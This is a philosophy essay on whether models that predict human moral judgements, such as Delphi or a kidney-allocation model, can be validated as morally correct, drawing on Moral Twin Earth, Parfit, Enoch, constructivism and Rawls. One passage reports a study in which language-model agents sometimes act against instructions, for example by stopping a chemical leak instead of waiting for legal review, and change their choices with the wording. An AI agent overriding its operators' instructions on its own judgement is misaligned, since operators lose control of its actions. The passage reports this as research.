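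Suppose Earth and Moral Twin Earth each have a learned model that correctly predicts every moral judgement anyone on that planet would make, and that represents the property regulating those judgements. A hospital has promised its only kidney to patient B, who would gain 10 years of life from it. Then patient A arrives, who would gain 20. Giving the kidney to A would produce more happiness. The Earth model outputs "right" for giving it to A, and the Twin Earth model outputs "wrong".

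The two outputs are compatible as predictions, because each is true of its own population. If Boyd's theory of reference is correct, they are also compatible as moral verdicts, because the Earth output means that giving A the kidney maximises happiness and the Twin Earth output means that it breaks faith with B. Both are true, so both models would satisfy the moral claim.

Horgan and Timmons think this gets the case wrong. If people from the two planets sat on the same transplant committee, they would seem to be arguing about what is right. Learning what regulates each planet's use of the word would not end the argument, whereas learning some chemistry would end an argument about water. If they really disagree, they cannot both be right. At least one of the models then gives a false moral verdict despite passing every possible test of prediction and explanation, and no further judgements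 from either planet could reveal which.

The objection matters most to naturalists who treat moral words like scientific ones. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attribute this approach to Boyd, Railton and David Brink, and argue that it turns their realism into relativism. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers consider any version of naturalism hopeless if the objection affects it. Jackson's version has a similar problem if the two planets would develop different mature moralities.

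### What naturalists can reply

Some philosophers distrust the intuition that the two planets disagree. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Caution about imaginary planets is reasonable, but the objection can be made without them. Someone on Earth can say, "This is the property that regulates how my community uses the word 'wrong', but there is nothing wrong with acts that have it." She may be mistaken, but she isn't contradicting herself. She would be if "wrong" simply meant whatever property regulates her community's use of the word.

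Another option is to accept that people on the two planets mean different things by "right" and say that the conflict is over what to do. The committee members want to do incompatible things with one kidney, so their conflict is real even if everything they say is true. This may describe the argument well, but it doesn't help much to validate a model. The hospital would have two morally correct models, one favouring A and the other B, and would still have to decide who gets the kidney.

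Naturalists can also change the theory of reference. According to *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), Cornell realists have struggled to make sense of genuine moral disagreement, and Brink has responded with a different account of causal regulation. *Good on Twin Earth* notes that we defer to scientists about what water is but not about what is good, and that we change our minds about justice when our moral theory changes. It suggests that moral words refer to the *normatively* significant kinds that regulate our moral beliefs, rather than those that matter in causal explanations. People on the two planets could then disagree about the same thing. But to find out whether the Earth model represents rightness, someone would have to work out which kinds are normatively significant, and that takes moral argument as well as data.

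David Copp, whose own theory identifies goodness with what promotes social cooperation, has explored several ways for naturalists to answer the Moral Twin Earth argument. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, reply that his efforts only make the difficulty clearer. The same dilemma tends to recur in these exchanges. If people's moral words automatically refer to whatever regulates their judgements, the best model of a community's judgements is a guide only to that community's moral truth. If the words can refer to something else, two communities can disagree about morality, but a perfect model of either community's judgements may be wrong about it.

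A naturalist could avoid this choice by denying that human communities are like the two planets. People everywhere need food, safety and cooperation, and if Railton is right, ignoring those needs causes trouble everywhere. Communities that started with different norms should then converge as they learn more and as excluded groups gain a voice. Researchers could look for this by fitting separate models to several societies and checking whether the models' verdicts differ less among people who are well informed about the facts. Convergence would be some evidence that the same property regulates judgements in all of them. The evidence would be stronger if the societies had different histories and prejudices, because shared ones could also produce agreement.

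## The non-naturalist case that prediction and explanation are not enough

Suppose that researchers have built a perfect kidney model. It predicts every judgement anyone makes about patients A and B, however they word the question, and it correctly represents the reasons behind each one. A naturalist like Boyd or Railton could treat it as evidence about moral properties, because on their views those properties help to cause people's judgements. A non-naturalist can agree that the model is perfect and still deny that it shows who should get the kidney. The argument is short:

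1. Facts about what people judge, and why, are natural facts.
2. Moral facts are not identical to natural facts, and natural facts alone do not establish them.
3. Success in predicting and explaining people's judgements establishes only facts about those judgements.
4. So no amount of such success establishes that the model's verdicts are morally correct.

The second premise is the controversial one, and it is easy to misread. Non-naturalists usually agree that the right choice depends on natural facts, such as how long each patient would live, but they deny that any list of natural facts implies the answer without a moral premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who infers that drinking beer is good because it is pleasant. G. E. Moore called this kind of inference the "naturalistic fallacy", but it is better described as an argument with a missing premise,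 "whatever is pleasant is good". A non-naturalist can even accept that premise while denying that goodness and pleasantness are the same property.

With a learned model, the missing premise might be that whatever informed people approve of is right, or that people's judgements about kidneys are usually correct. If either is true, the model's success supports the moral claim, but none of the tests described so far gives any reason to believe either. Jiang and colleagues accept something similar about Delphi. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them, and say that additional arguments would be needed to show that everyone should agree with the opinions Delphi registers.

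### Moore's open question

Moore supported the second premise with the *open question argument*, which applies to any definition of a moral word in natural terms, such as "'right' means 'what everyone would approve of'". Suppose the perfect model predicts that everyone would approve of giving the kidney to A. Someone can still ask, "But is it right?" She may be wrong to doubt it, but she isn't confused about what the words mean. By contrast, anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried has misunderstood the word "bachelor". If the definition were correct, asking whether the act is right would show the same kind of misunderstanding.

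A naturalist who accepts the definition will reply that the question about the kidney only seems open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the argument that allows for this. In that version, the question *seems* open to competent speakers, and the best explanation is that it is open. But there could be other explanations. For example, people may follow rules for using "right" that they wouldn't recognise in writing, as they do with rules of grammar. Non-naturalists answer that competent speakers who agree about everything else disagree far more about morality than about grammar.

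Naturalists' best reply uses the water example. Competent speakers can also ask whether H2O is water, so an open question shows at most that two concepts differ, and two concepts can pick out one property. Moore did not sharply distinguish concepts from properties, according to PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy*. His argument also does not count against naturalists such as Sturgeon, who think that moral properties are natural but do not reduce to any others.

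Moore's argument is still useful because it shows that nobody can validate a model's verdicts just by defining "right" as whatever people approve of. But rightness could turn out to be a natural property. McPherson (2015) reports in *Open question argument* that philosophers who want to rescue more of the argument tend to appeal to the role of moral concepts in deciding what to do.

### Parfit's objection from normativity

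Derek Parfit made an objection of this kind in *On What Matters* (2011). It concerns *normative* facts, which are facts about what we have reason to do. Suppose that your hotel is on fire and you can save your life only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save you, and another that you would choose to jump if you knew all the facts. Parfit thought that the fact that you *should* jump is normative, and that normative and natural facts are too different to be identical, just as a river could not be a sonnet.

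Suppose a transplant committee learns from the perfect model that 93% of the public would favour patient A, mostly because A would live longer. A committee member can ask whether this is a reason to vote for A. She may decide that it is, perhaps because transplants depend on public trust. But that would be her own judgement about how much public opinion should count, which is not part of the model's forecast.

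Parfit also answered the example of water and H2O. He argued that some everyday concepts have a gap for science to fill. People thought of heat as the property, whatever it is, that melts ice and burns skin, and physicists found that property. Parfit thought that normative concepts have no such gap. Boyd's and Jackson's accounts of "good" both give it one, so his answer works only if those accounts are already wrong.

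Parfit's objection also relies heavily on the impression that normative and natural facts are different in kind, which a naturalist can explain without accepting that they are. The concept of a reason guides decisions, unlike the concept of a survey result, so thoughts about the two will feel different even if they concern the same property. Similarly, many philosophers think that pain is activity in neurons, even though the two seem nothing alike.

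The objection is more convincing against some proposals than others. It is hard to believe that being right just *is* being popular. It is easier to believe that an act's wrongness consists in the harm it does to people's interests, as Railton might say, because people at least treat harm as a reason. Parfit would reply that this confuses the fact that an act would hurt someone, which gives us a reason not to do it, with the further fact that it gives us that reason.

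### Enoch on deliberation

Harman's challenge also applies to non-natural facts. If we should believe only in what our best explanations require, we should not believe in them. David Enoch accepts that irreducibly normative truths are not needed for explanation, but he argues in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* that they are indispensable for deliberation.

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument as it appears in Enoch's 2011 book, *Taking Morality Seriously*. In simpler words, it runs:

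1. If we cannot do without something in a project that we cannot reasonably abandon, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. Deliberating about what to do is a project of this kind.
3. We cannot deliberate without irreducibly normative truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

We also cannot reasonably abandon the project of explaining the world, and Enoch thinks this entitles physicists to believe in electrons. His third premise appeals to what deliberating is like. People who deliberate feel that they are trying to arrive at objectively right answers, as the review of *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts it. A committee member who agonises over two patients is trying to find the better choice, not to predict her own vote. If she thought that neither choice could be better, she might as well toss a coin.

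She does seem to need to think that one answer is better, but it is less clear that she needs to think of this as a *non-natural* truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this doubt and notes that much of the argument is an attempt to show that rival accounts of moral belief are inadequate for deliberation.

Worsnip objects to the first premise. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever is making an inference to the best explanation, and nobody could explain much without inferences like this. That is a good reason to trust the method, and so to believe in electrons, which we infer in the same way. The corresponding method for deliberation would be to infer that something exists because deliberation presupposes it. But a doctor deciding whom to treat does not use that method. Only philosophers who study deliberation use it, and people can reasonably abandon philosophy. So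 Enoch's defence of believing in electrons does not extend to normative truths.

This is a serious problem, because the comparison with explanation was supposed to make the first premise plausible. A more general worry is that if deliberation turned out to require a demanding kind of free will, it would not follow that we have it. Kelley's *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* tries to repair the argument by claiming that we need to believe in normative facts to inquire successfully, which ties the belief more closely to finding things out.

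Even if Enoch's argument fails, a non-naturalist can question whether explanation is the only ground for belief. Calling an explanation "the best" is itself an evaluation, and it isn't obvious that the standards for a good explanation help to explain any observation. Someone who accepts only what helps to explain observations may therefore have to give up the standards they use to judge explanations.

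Even if Enoch's argument succeeds, it shows only that there are normative truths for a model to get right or wrong, not what any of them are. To validate the kidney model, a non-naturalist also needs a way to discover particular moral truths.

### Intuitions as evidence

The usual proposal is to rely on intuitions. Michael Huemer defends this in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). By his definition, an intuition is how something seems to a person when she thinks about it, before she reasons to a conclusion. He holds that if something seems true to someone, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. The same principle covers perception. A straight stick in water looks bent, which gives someone a reason to think it is bent until she learns how water refracts light.

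On this view, human judgements can be moral evidence even though moral facts do not cause them. When visitors discovered that Delphi approved of genocide if it created jobs, they knew it was mistaken without polling the annotators. It was obvious to them that genocide is wrong, and Huemer would say that this was evidence about genocide as well as about them. A held-out judgement can also be moral evidence. A match between the model and the judgement always supports the prediction claim, and it supports the moral claim to the extent that we should trust the judgement.

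Psychological findings can then give us reason to doubt an intuition. If a respondent learns that she chose patient A only because A came first on the page, her intuition that A should get the kidney is no longer much evidence that A should. The reversals that Landy and colleagues found are a reason to be cautious about both verdicts. A non-naturalist can therefore use research on what produces judgements, mainly to identify which intuitions to discount. An intuition that survives every such test could still be false.

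One objection is that the principle justifies too many beliefs. Refusing to rent to Roma people may simply seem right to a man who grew up surrounded by contempt for them. Huemer can reply that the man would soon have grounds for doubt if he met a few Roma families or noticed how his neighbours formed their opinions. Until then, the principle gives him some justification for his prejudice, which is uncomfortable even though a justified belief can be false.

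A more serious problem is whether intuitions are reliable. We can trust our eyes most of the time because light connects them to what we see, such as the stick. On many accounts, non-natural properties have no effects, so they cannot cause our intuitions, which are psychological states with ordinary causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if our intuitions matched these properties.

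### Moral fixed points

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have proposed that the meaning of moral concepts guarantees the truth of some moral propositions, which they call *moral fixed points*. *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (Evers and Streumer 2016) gives several of their examples, including that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation and that there is some reason to help people in distress if this is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. They hold that a set of rules without the fixed points would not be a morality, and that anyone who denies them either lacks the relevant concepts or fails to see what those concepts imply.

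This would make some verdicts a test of competence. A developer could write hundreds of cases that fall under the fixed points, set them in unfamiliar surroundings and check the model's answers without asking anyone else. A model that approved of killing for fun would fail even if every annotator had approved too, much as a model that called a four-sided figure a triangle would fail at geometry.

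The test would be of limited use. The fixed points hold only *pro tanto*, meaning that each identifies something that counts for or against an act but may be outweighed. A developer would therefore have to ask whether an act is wrong in any respect, whereas Delphi and the kidney model give overall verdicts. None of the fixed points implies how many years of life should count for as much as one dependant, so two models could pass the whole test and still disagree about most pairs of patients.

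Evers and Streumer doubt that the fixed points are conceptual truths. They compare them with the claim that God rewards benevolence. A Christian may think this claim is essential to Christianity, but it isn't true simply in virtue of the concepts of benevolence and God, because those concepts don't guarantee that God exists. At most it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Likewise, the concept of wrongness guarantees only that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is wrong, can agree with that.

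Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that wrongness is unlike God, because an act needs only natural features like those of recreational slaughter to be wrong. Evers and Streumer answer by imagining an "anti-moralist", who has a concept that guides his choices and his blame exactly as "wrong" guides ours, but who applies it to *stopping* recreational slaughter. If our concept is enough to make our verdicts true, his seems enough to make his true. Most non-naturalists would say that only our concept picks out a property that acts really have. But that requires a moral fact beyond the concepts, which Cuneo and Shafer-Landau had hoped to avoid.

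I think the objection weakens the theory more than the test. Any model worth testing outputs "wrong" for some act, even if only a minor one such as playing the drums at night. If it also approves of slaughtering people for fun, it violates even the conditional version of the fixed point. A developer can therefore use these cases to catch incompetent models without first refuting error theory. Passing them is weak evidence that a model is right about anything else.

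### Does averaging approach the moral truth?

Even if a single intuition is unreliable, averaging many moral judgements might approach moral truth, as averaging people's guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility on behalf of moral realists, without taking a position on it.

Averaging works on marbles only under certain conditions. Let b be the error that everyone tends to make on every jar, σ the typical size of a person's remaining error, and ρ the correlation between two people's remaining errors. With n people, the expected squared error of the average is

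b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the last term shrinks as more people guess. Suppose σ is 100 marbles and b is zero. If errors are independent, the average of 101 guesses is typically off by about 10 marbles. If the correlation between errors is 0.2, the average is typically off by about 46, and a million more guesses would only bring this down to about 45.

For verdicts with two options, such as "right" and "wrong", the corresponding result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns majority votes. If each of 101 independent judges has a probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is the chance of getting at least 51 correct votes:

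P = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The theorem implies that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if people are slightly better than chance at moral questions, and very likely to be wrong if they are slightly worse. The votes do not show which is the case. We should expect a split of about 61 to 40 whether each judge is 60% likely to be right or 60% likely to be wrong. Someone who considers these possibilities equally likely and has no other evidence learns nothing from the vote about which answer is correct. A model fitted to the votes would be the same in both cases.

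With marbles, we can check the estimates by emptying the jar and counting. The nearest moral equivalent would be to test the judges on the fixed points, where nearly all of them would do well. But people who judge reliably whether killing for fun is wrong may still be unreliable on moral questions about kidneys, just as someone who can count five marbles may be very bad at estimating five thousand.

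It is also unrealistic to assume that judges are independent, because people share prejudices. Suppose that each judge has a 70% chance of being right on 80% of questions, but a common prejudice lowers this to 20% on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But a large majority vote is almost always right on the unaffected questions and almost always wrong on the others, so it is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected from independent judges. Adding more judges with the same prejudice does not help. Delphi's 1.7 million judgements are therefore much less reassuring than the same number of independent judgements would be, since most came from people of similar backgrounds. Recruiting judges from other societies would help with local prejudices, but not with a bias that all humans share.

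### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution may have given us such a bias. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants than parents who did not, which helps explain why nearly everyone now thinks so.

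A realist can say that evolution's influence on our moral judgements is unrelated to the moral truth. In that case, it would be remarkable luck if our judgements had ended up close to what is right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Alternatively, the realist can say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific hypothesis, because caring for children spreads a parent's genes whether or not it is right, so the truth of the judgement adds nothing to the explanation.

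In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the view that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. But tracking normally requires the facts to affect what happens. This fits Railton's view, on which injustice causes unrest, better than a non-naturalist view on which moral facts have no effects.

Non-naturalists therefore tend to look for a *third factor* that explains both why we hold certain moral beliefs and why those beliefs are true. Enoch (2010) offers a well-known reply of this kind in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. Selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If survival is at least somewhat good, beliefs that promote it will tend to be true. Our beliefs and the moral truths then agree without either influencing the other, as two clocks can agree because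 the same person set both.

The obvious objection is that selection would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it is. Enoch's defenders can answer that we cannot check any basic source of belief without relying on it. Scientists who study the reliability of eyesight, for example, have to use their eyes. This is a fair reply to a critic who demands a defence of morality with no moral premises.

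However, creatures with very different values could defend themselves in the same way. Charles Darwin imagined people who had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, among whom unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These people could say that the success of the hive is good, that selection favoured beliefs which promote it, and that their beliefs therefore tend to be true. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might reply that a system which allowed too much killing would not be a morality, but that reply would help only with verdicts that the fixed points cover. The third-factor reply explains how our judgements could be reliable if its moral premise is true, but it gives no independent evidence for that premise.

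Even if we grant that survival is good, the reply supports some judgements more than others. It gives us some reason to trust the widespread judgement that a kidney should go to someone whose life it would save, and much less reason to trust a tendency to favour members of our own group over strangers. Selection may have encouraged that tendency too, but a stranger's survival is as good as anyone else's. The goodness of survival would therefore give no support to a kidney model that learned to rank strangers lower.

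## Validation without independent moral facts

Naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about what moral facts are, but both think there are some for a model to get right. If no moral facts hold independently of people's attitudes, it is less clear what a score for moral verdicts measures. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, conclude that nobody can benchmark ethics at all. A benchmark is a dataset combined with a metric, such as ETHICS with accuracy. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

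1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare the model's outputs with.
2. In ethics, there is a ground truth only if moral realism is true, and researchers can use it only if they know the moral facts.
3. Philosophers dispute moral realism, so researchers cannot take it for granted.
4. So researchers cannot benchmark ethics, and should talk about the values of particular people instead.

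The premises do not establish the conclusion. A disputed assumption may still be true, so the premises show at most that researchers who claim to benchmark ethics should defend realism. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore add that benchmarking would fail even if realism were true, because a deployed system will encounter rare situations that no dataset contains, and its mistakes there can hurt people. Benchmarks for medical diagnosis have the same limit, which restricts how far a score generalises but does not make the score meaningless.

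### Does a ground truth need realism?

The first premise is reasonable for any score that counts right answers, but a ground truth can depend on people. For example, "colour" is the correct British spelling only because British writers accept it, but a developer can still test a spell-checker against it.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "realism" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism uses a minimal definition, on which moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. The second premise is then close to a truism, but realism then includes many views on which moral truth depends on us. The stricter definition given at the start, which the encyclopedia elsewhere describes as traditional, also requires moral facts to be mind-independent. On that definition, the premise is false if constructivism is true.

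*Constructivism* holds that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, or on what follows from the standpoint of someone who has to decide what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), the view is appealing because it would make moral truths objective and independent of our actual judgements without requiring moral facts that exist prior to such agreement. If there are such truths, a benchmark could use them as its correct answers.

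Even if moral realism were true, developers would need to know the moral facts to validate a model against them. LaCroix and Luccioni describe a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy bystander off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would push him, but a Kantian would not. Both can be realists, so a developer who knew that realism was true would still not know which answer to mark correct. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that realism turns the problem into one of estimation but supplies no method for inferring correct values from behavioural data.

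A benchmark does not need every moral fact. Arithmetic tests are uncontroversial, even though philosophers dispute whether numbers exist, because competent people agree about the answers. Moral fixed points, such as the wrongness of killing for fun, can serve as test items in the same way. This works only where people agree, and people have sometimes agreed on terrible things.

LaCroix and Luccioni's advice to talk about values is still useful because it makes researchers state whose values a model represents, which the prediction claim also requires. A company whose car matches the average answer in the Moral Machine survey could then say that the car matches those respondents, but could not advertise it as ethical. However, the advice leaves open how to criticise the values once a model has captured them. LaCroix and Luccioni make such criticisms themselves. For example, they object to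 computer-vision tasks that put make-up on images of women's faces because these reinforce sexism, and they mean more than that some named group dislikes the tasks.

### A population that approves of slavery

Suppose 95% of the free citizens in a slaveholding society judge that owning people is permissible. A learned model predicts their judgements perfectly and represents their reasons correctly. A realist can say that the model's verdict on slavery is false. The table shows what the alternatives to realism allow us to say.

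| View | What the model can get right | What counts as its error |
|---|---|---|
| Error theory | What people judge and why | Misreporting their judgements or reasons; every moral verdict is also untrue |
| Relativism | What is right by a group's standards | A verdict that those standards do not support |
| Expressivism | What attitudes people have | Misreporting those attitudes; as a moral verdict, anything the evaluator rejects |
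| Constructivism | What the correct procedure or standpoint supports | Any verdict that it does not support, even if everybody gives it |

An error theorist could compare the model to one fitted to the judgements of chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. That model could predict exactly how much phlogiston the chemists would attribute to a log, but every attribution would be false. In her view, a rival model that outputs "wrong" for slavery is no closer to the truth. She can still point out that citizens approve of slavery partly because they falsely believe that enslaved people are content, and she can hate slavery and oppose any use of the model. But if the citizens learned the facts and approved anyway, she could not say that they or the model had made a moral mistake.

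Relativism has more trouble with this case. In its simplest version, an act is right in a society if most members approve of it, so correctly predicting the majority's verdict also gives the correct moral verdict for that society. If most members approve of slavery, an abolitionist there is mistaken by definition until she persuades a majority. Outsiders can say that slavery is wrong by their own standards, but the citizens can agree with that and continue the practice.

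A relativist can improve on this by tying moral truth to a society's basic standards instead of its verdicts. If the citizens approve of slavery but also hold that nobody should lose their freedom without having committed a crime, their approval may violate their own standards. A model that learned this approval would then have learned a mistake. This criticism works only if the society happens to have standards that conflict with its verdicts.

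The relativist must also decide who belongs to the society. If half of the population is enslaved and every enslaved person objects, approval falls from 95% among free citizens to less than 48% among everyone, and the majority verdict reverses. The survey of free citizens cannot show whether enslaved people should count, because that is a moral question, and one the citizens would probably answer badly.

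*Expressivism*, a noncognitivist view, allows much more criticism than people often expect. An expressivist can say that slavery is wrong and would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. This expresses her disapproval of slavery in all circumstances, including those in which everybody approves. She can even call the model's verdict false, if "it is false that slavery is permissible" commits her to nothing more than "slavery is not permissible". She could build a benchmark from verdicts she endorses, and the slaveholders' model would fail it.

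A slaveholder can also build a benchmark, and he and the expressivist will each say that the other's is wrong. Neither can appeal to moral facts independent of their attitudes, though each can look for false beliefs and inconsistencies in the other's position. How serious a loss this is depends on how much realists can offer. A realist who says that slavery is wrong independently of anyone's attitudes also has to persuade the slaveholder, who may claim that he is the one who is right about the independent facts.

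Constructivists can say that the whole population is mistaken. John Rawls proposed that principles of justice are those people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*). Citizens who did not know whether they would be owners or slaves would have a strong reason to reject slavery. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, argues instead that anyone who values anything must, to be coherent, value humanity in themselves and in others. Her example is a Mafioso who cannot justify his conduct by universal principles, and a slaveholder seems to be in the same position.

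The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to Korsgaard. Some critics think she assumes, without saying so, a realist premise about the value of humanity. Others argue that something can be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. If the second objection is right, a slaveholder could value his own projects and deny that enslaved people matter without contradicting himself.

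Other constructivists would accept that result. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) rejects the usual procedural description of constructivism and characterises it by the practical standpoint instead. On the Humean version, which she defends, what someone has reason to do follows from the values they start with. A slaveholder whose values were thoroughly coherent might then be making no mistake.

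A constructivist who wants to validate a model must first choose a version of constructivism, because the details of the procedure can change the result. Some people behind the veil of ignorance might accept the risk of slavery if they knew that only 2% of the population would be enslaved, but not if they didn't know the figure. *The Specification Trap* argues that behavioural data cannot determine which version is correct, and the slaveholders' judgements certainly could not. Constructivism can supply a ground truth, but somebody has to defend the chosen procedure and work out what it implies.

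### Reasonableness instead of ground truth

In practice, most researchers compare models with people or experts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, 28 assessed whether the verdicts were consistent, and 10 assessed whether they were reasonable. Some papers did more than one of these. While 33 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, none investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on those justifications.

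The survey shows that researchers have rarely tried anything other than a reference standard. The 52 papers that used one did not necessarily claim to measure moral truth, since researchers can use a standard without treating it as the truth.

Snoswell and colleagues want to replace ground truth for a different reason from LaCroix and Luccioni's. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, whatever the metaphysics. Researchers who want one correct answer from a divided group have to combine its judgements, and the result may be incoherent. Suppose three people rank three patients for a kidney as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a model that followed the majority on every pair would have no consistent ranking of the patients.

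They propose to ask of a model what people in a pluralistic society ask of one another, which is to be reasonable. Drawing on Rawls, they say that a reasonable agent

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can justify them with adequate reasons
- is consistent across morally similar situations
- makes reasonable mistakes

Such an agent makes cooperation easier because others can predict how it will respond to reasons, even when they disagree with it. The proposal suits the kidney model well because an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether one dependant is worth six years of life. She can accept a range of weights and still reject a model that denies kidneys to poor patients.

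Someone has to set the acceptable range, but Snoswell and colleagues say little about how. They describe the question as unresearched, which seems inconsistent with their own count of 10 papers on reasonableness. If researchers set the range by polling a slaveholding society, slavery would fall inside it and abolition might fall outside. Snoswell and colleagues could reply that they allow for ground truth in extreme cases, and that slavery is surely one. That is a sensible answer, but classing slavery as an extreme case is a moral judgement.

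Testing for consistency also requires moral judgement, because no two situations are alike in every way and whoever writes the test must decide which differences matter. The slaveholders' model might output "wrong" when someone beats a free man and "permissible" when someone beats a slave. An abolitionist would call this inconsistent, but a slaveholder would say that the cases differ in a way that matters. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that any sensible description of a moral decision has to separate its morally relevant features from the rest. For example, the number of people who need a doctor is relevant to a donation, but the doctors' eye colour is not.

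### Testing structure before content

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to assume less. They propose four conditions that a system should meet before anyone asks whether its values are the right ones:

- *Verdict stability*: rewording a situation does not change the verdict.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise along one dimension, the verdict may change once but does not swing back and forth.
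- *Decisiveness*: the system does not give opposite verdicts to the same case on different runs.
- *Pareto viability*: the system does not choose an option when every stakeholder prefers another one that every relevant authority permits.

Libert and colleagues tested nine language models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent could stop a chemical leak but had instructions to wait for legal review. In another, it could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could answer a customer's question about data policies or just link to the policy. Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and they ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. They then added information that made one option clearly better and ran more trials.

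No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. Each model's overall score averaged between 0.53 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test did not favour one side of a dilemma. On data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually followed the instruction to hold back, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80.

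Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. Their three scripted scenarios are too few to support that claim, and without human participants it is unclear how much better people would do. The result about wording is still important, because it means that a high score on a single phrasing is poor evidence about a model's values.

They call Pareto viability their only normative commitment, and accept that people could contest their judgements about who has legitimate authority. But the other conditions also involve normative judgements. To check stability, they had to decide which changes of wording make no moral difference. Decisiveness is more controversial. Its score is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) across the levels of stakes, where p is how often the system takes the action. A system that tossed a coin between two patients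 with equal claims to a kidney would score 0, although many people think a lottery is the fairest way to choose between them. A system that picked patient A 60% of the time, to reflect how people divide in the running example, would score only 0.04.

These assumptions are much weaker than a full moral theory, and most of them are easy to accept. However, the slaveholders' model could satisfy all four conditions. It could rate slavery as acceptable in every wording, at every level of stakes and on every run. Pareto viability would not rule it out, because owners prefer slavery and enslaved people prefer freedom, so neither option has everyone's support. Libert and colleagues intend their conditions as a minimum, and would not claim that a model is good because it meets them. To reject the slaveholders' model, an evaluator has to judge that the freedom of enslaved people matters more than their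 owners' wish to keep them.

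## Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

The slaveholders' model passes tests of structure because its verdicts fit together, so a critic has to find fault with the judgements it learned from. The critic can do this without settling what moral facts are, by asking which judgements people make in good conditions and which they keep after thinking them through.

Rawls set out a procedure of this kind in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He thought the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for validating and invalidating moral rules, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist or on what causes moral judgements. He compared this to science, which depends on reliable ways of weighing evidence. If he is right, realists and anti-realists can use the same method, even if they disagree about what its results mean.

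### The 1951 procedure

The procedure selects judges, then selects some of their judgements, and then looks for principles that reproduce those judgements. A competent judge

- is at least normally intelligent
- knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and also the facts of the case
- is reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and allowing for one's own prejudices
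- understands the conflicting interests, through experience or imagination, and considers each as carefully as if it were their own

Rawls did not require competent judges to accept any particular moral principles. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it, and that argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principle to count as competent. He also refused to define competence by race or class, as he thought ideologies typically do.

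Even competent people judge badly when they are frightened or have money at stake. Rawls therefore used only their *considered judgements*, which have to meet seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally.
3. The case is an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and preferably an ordinary case that is not especially difficult.
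4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times and places.
7. The judge did not reach the verdict by systematically applying ethical principles.

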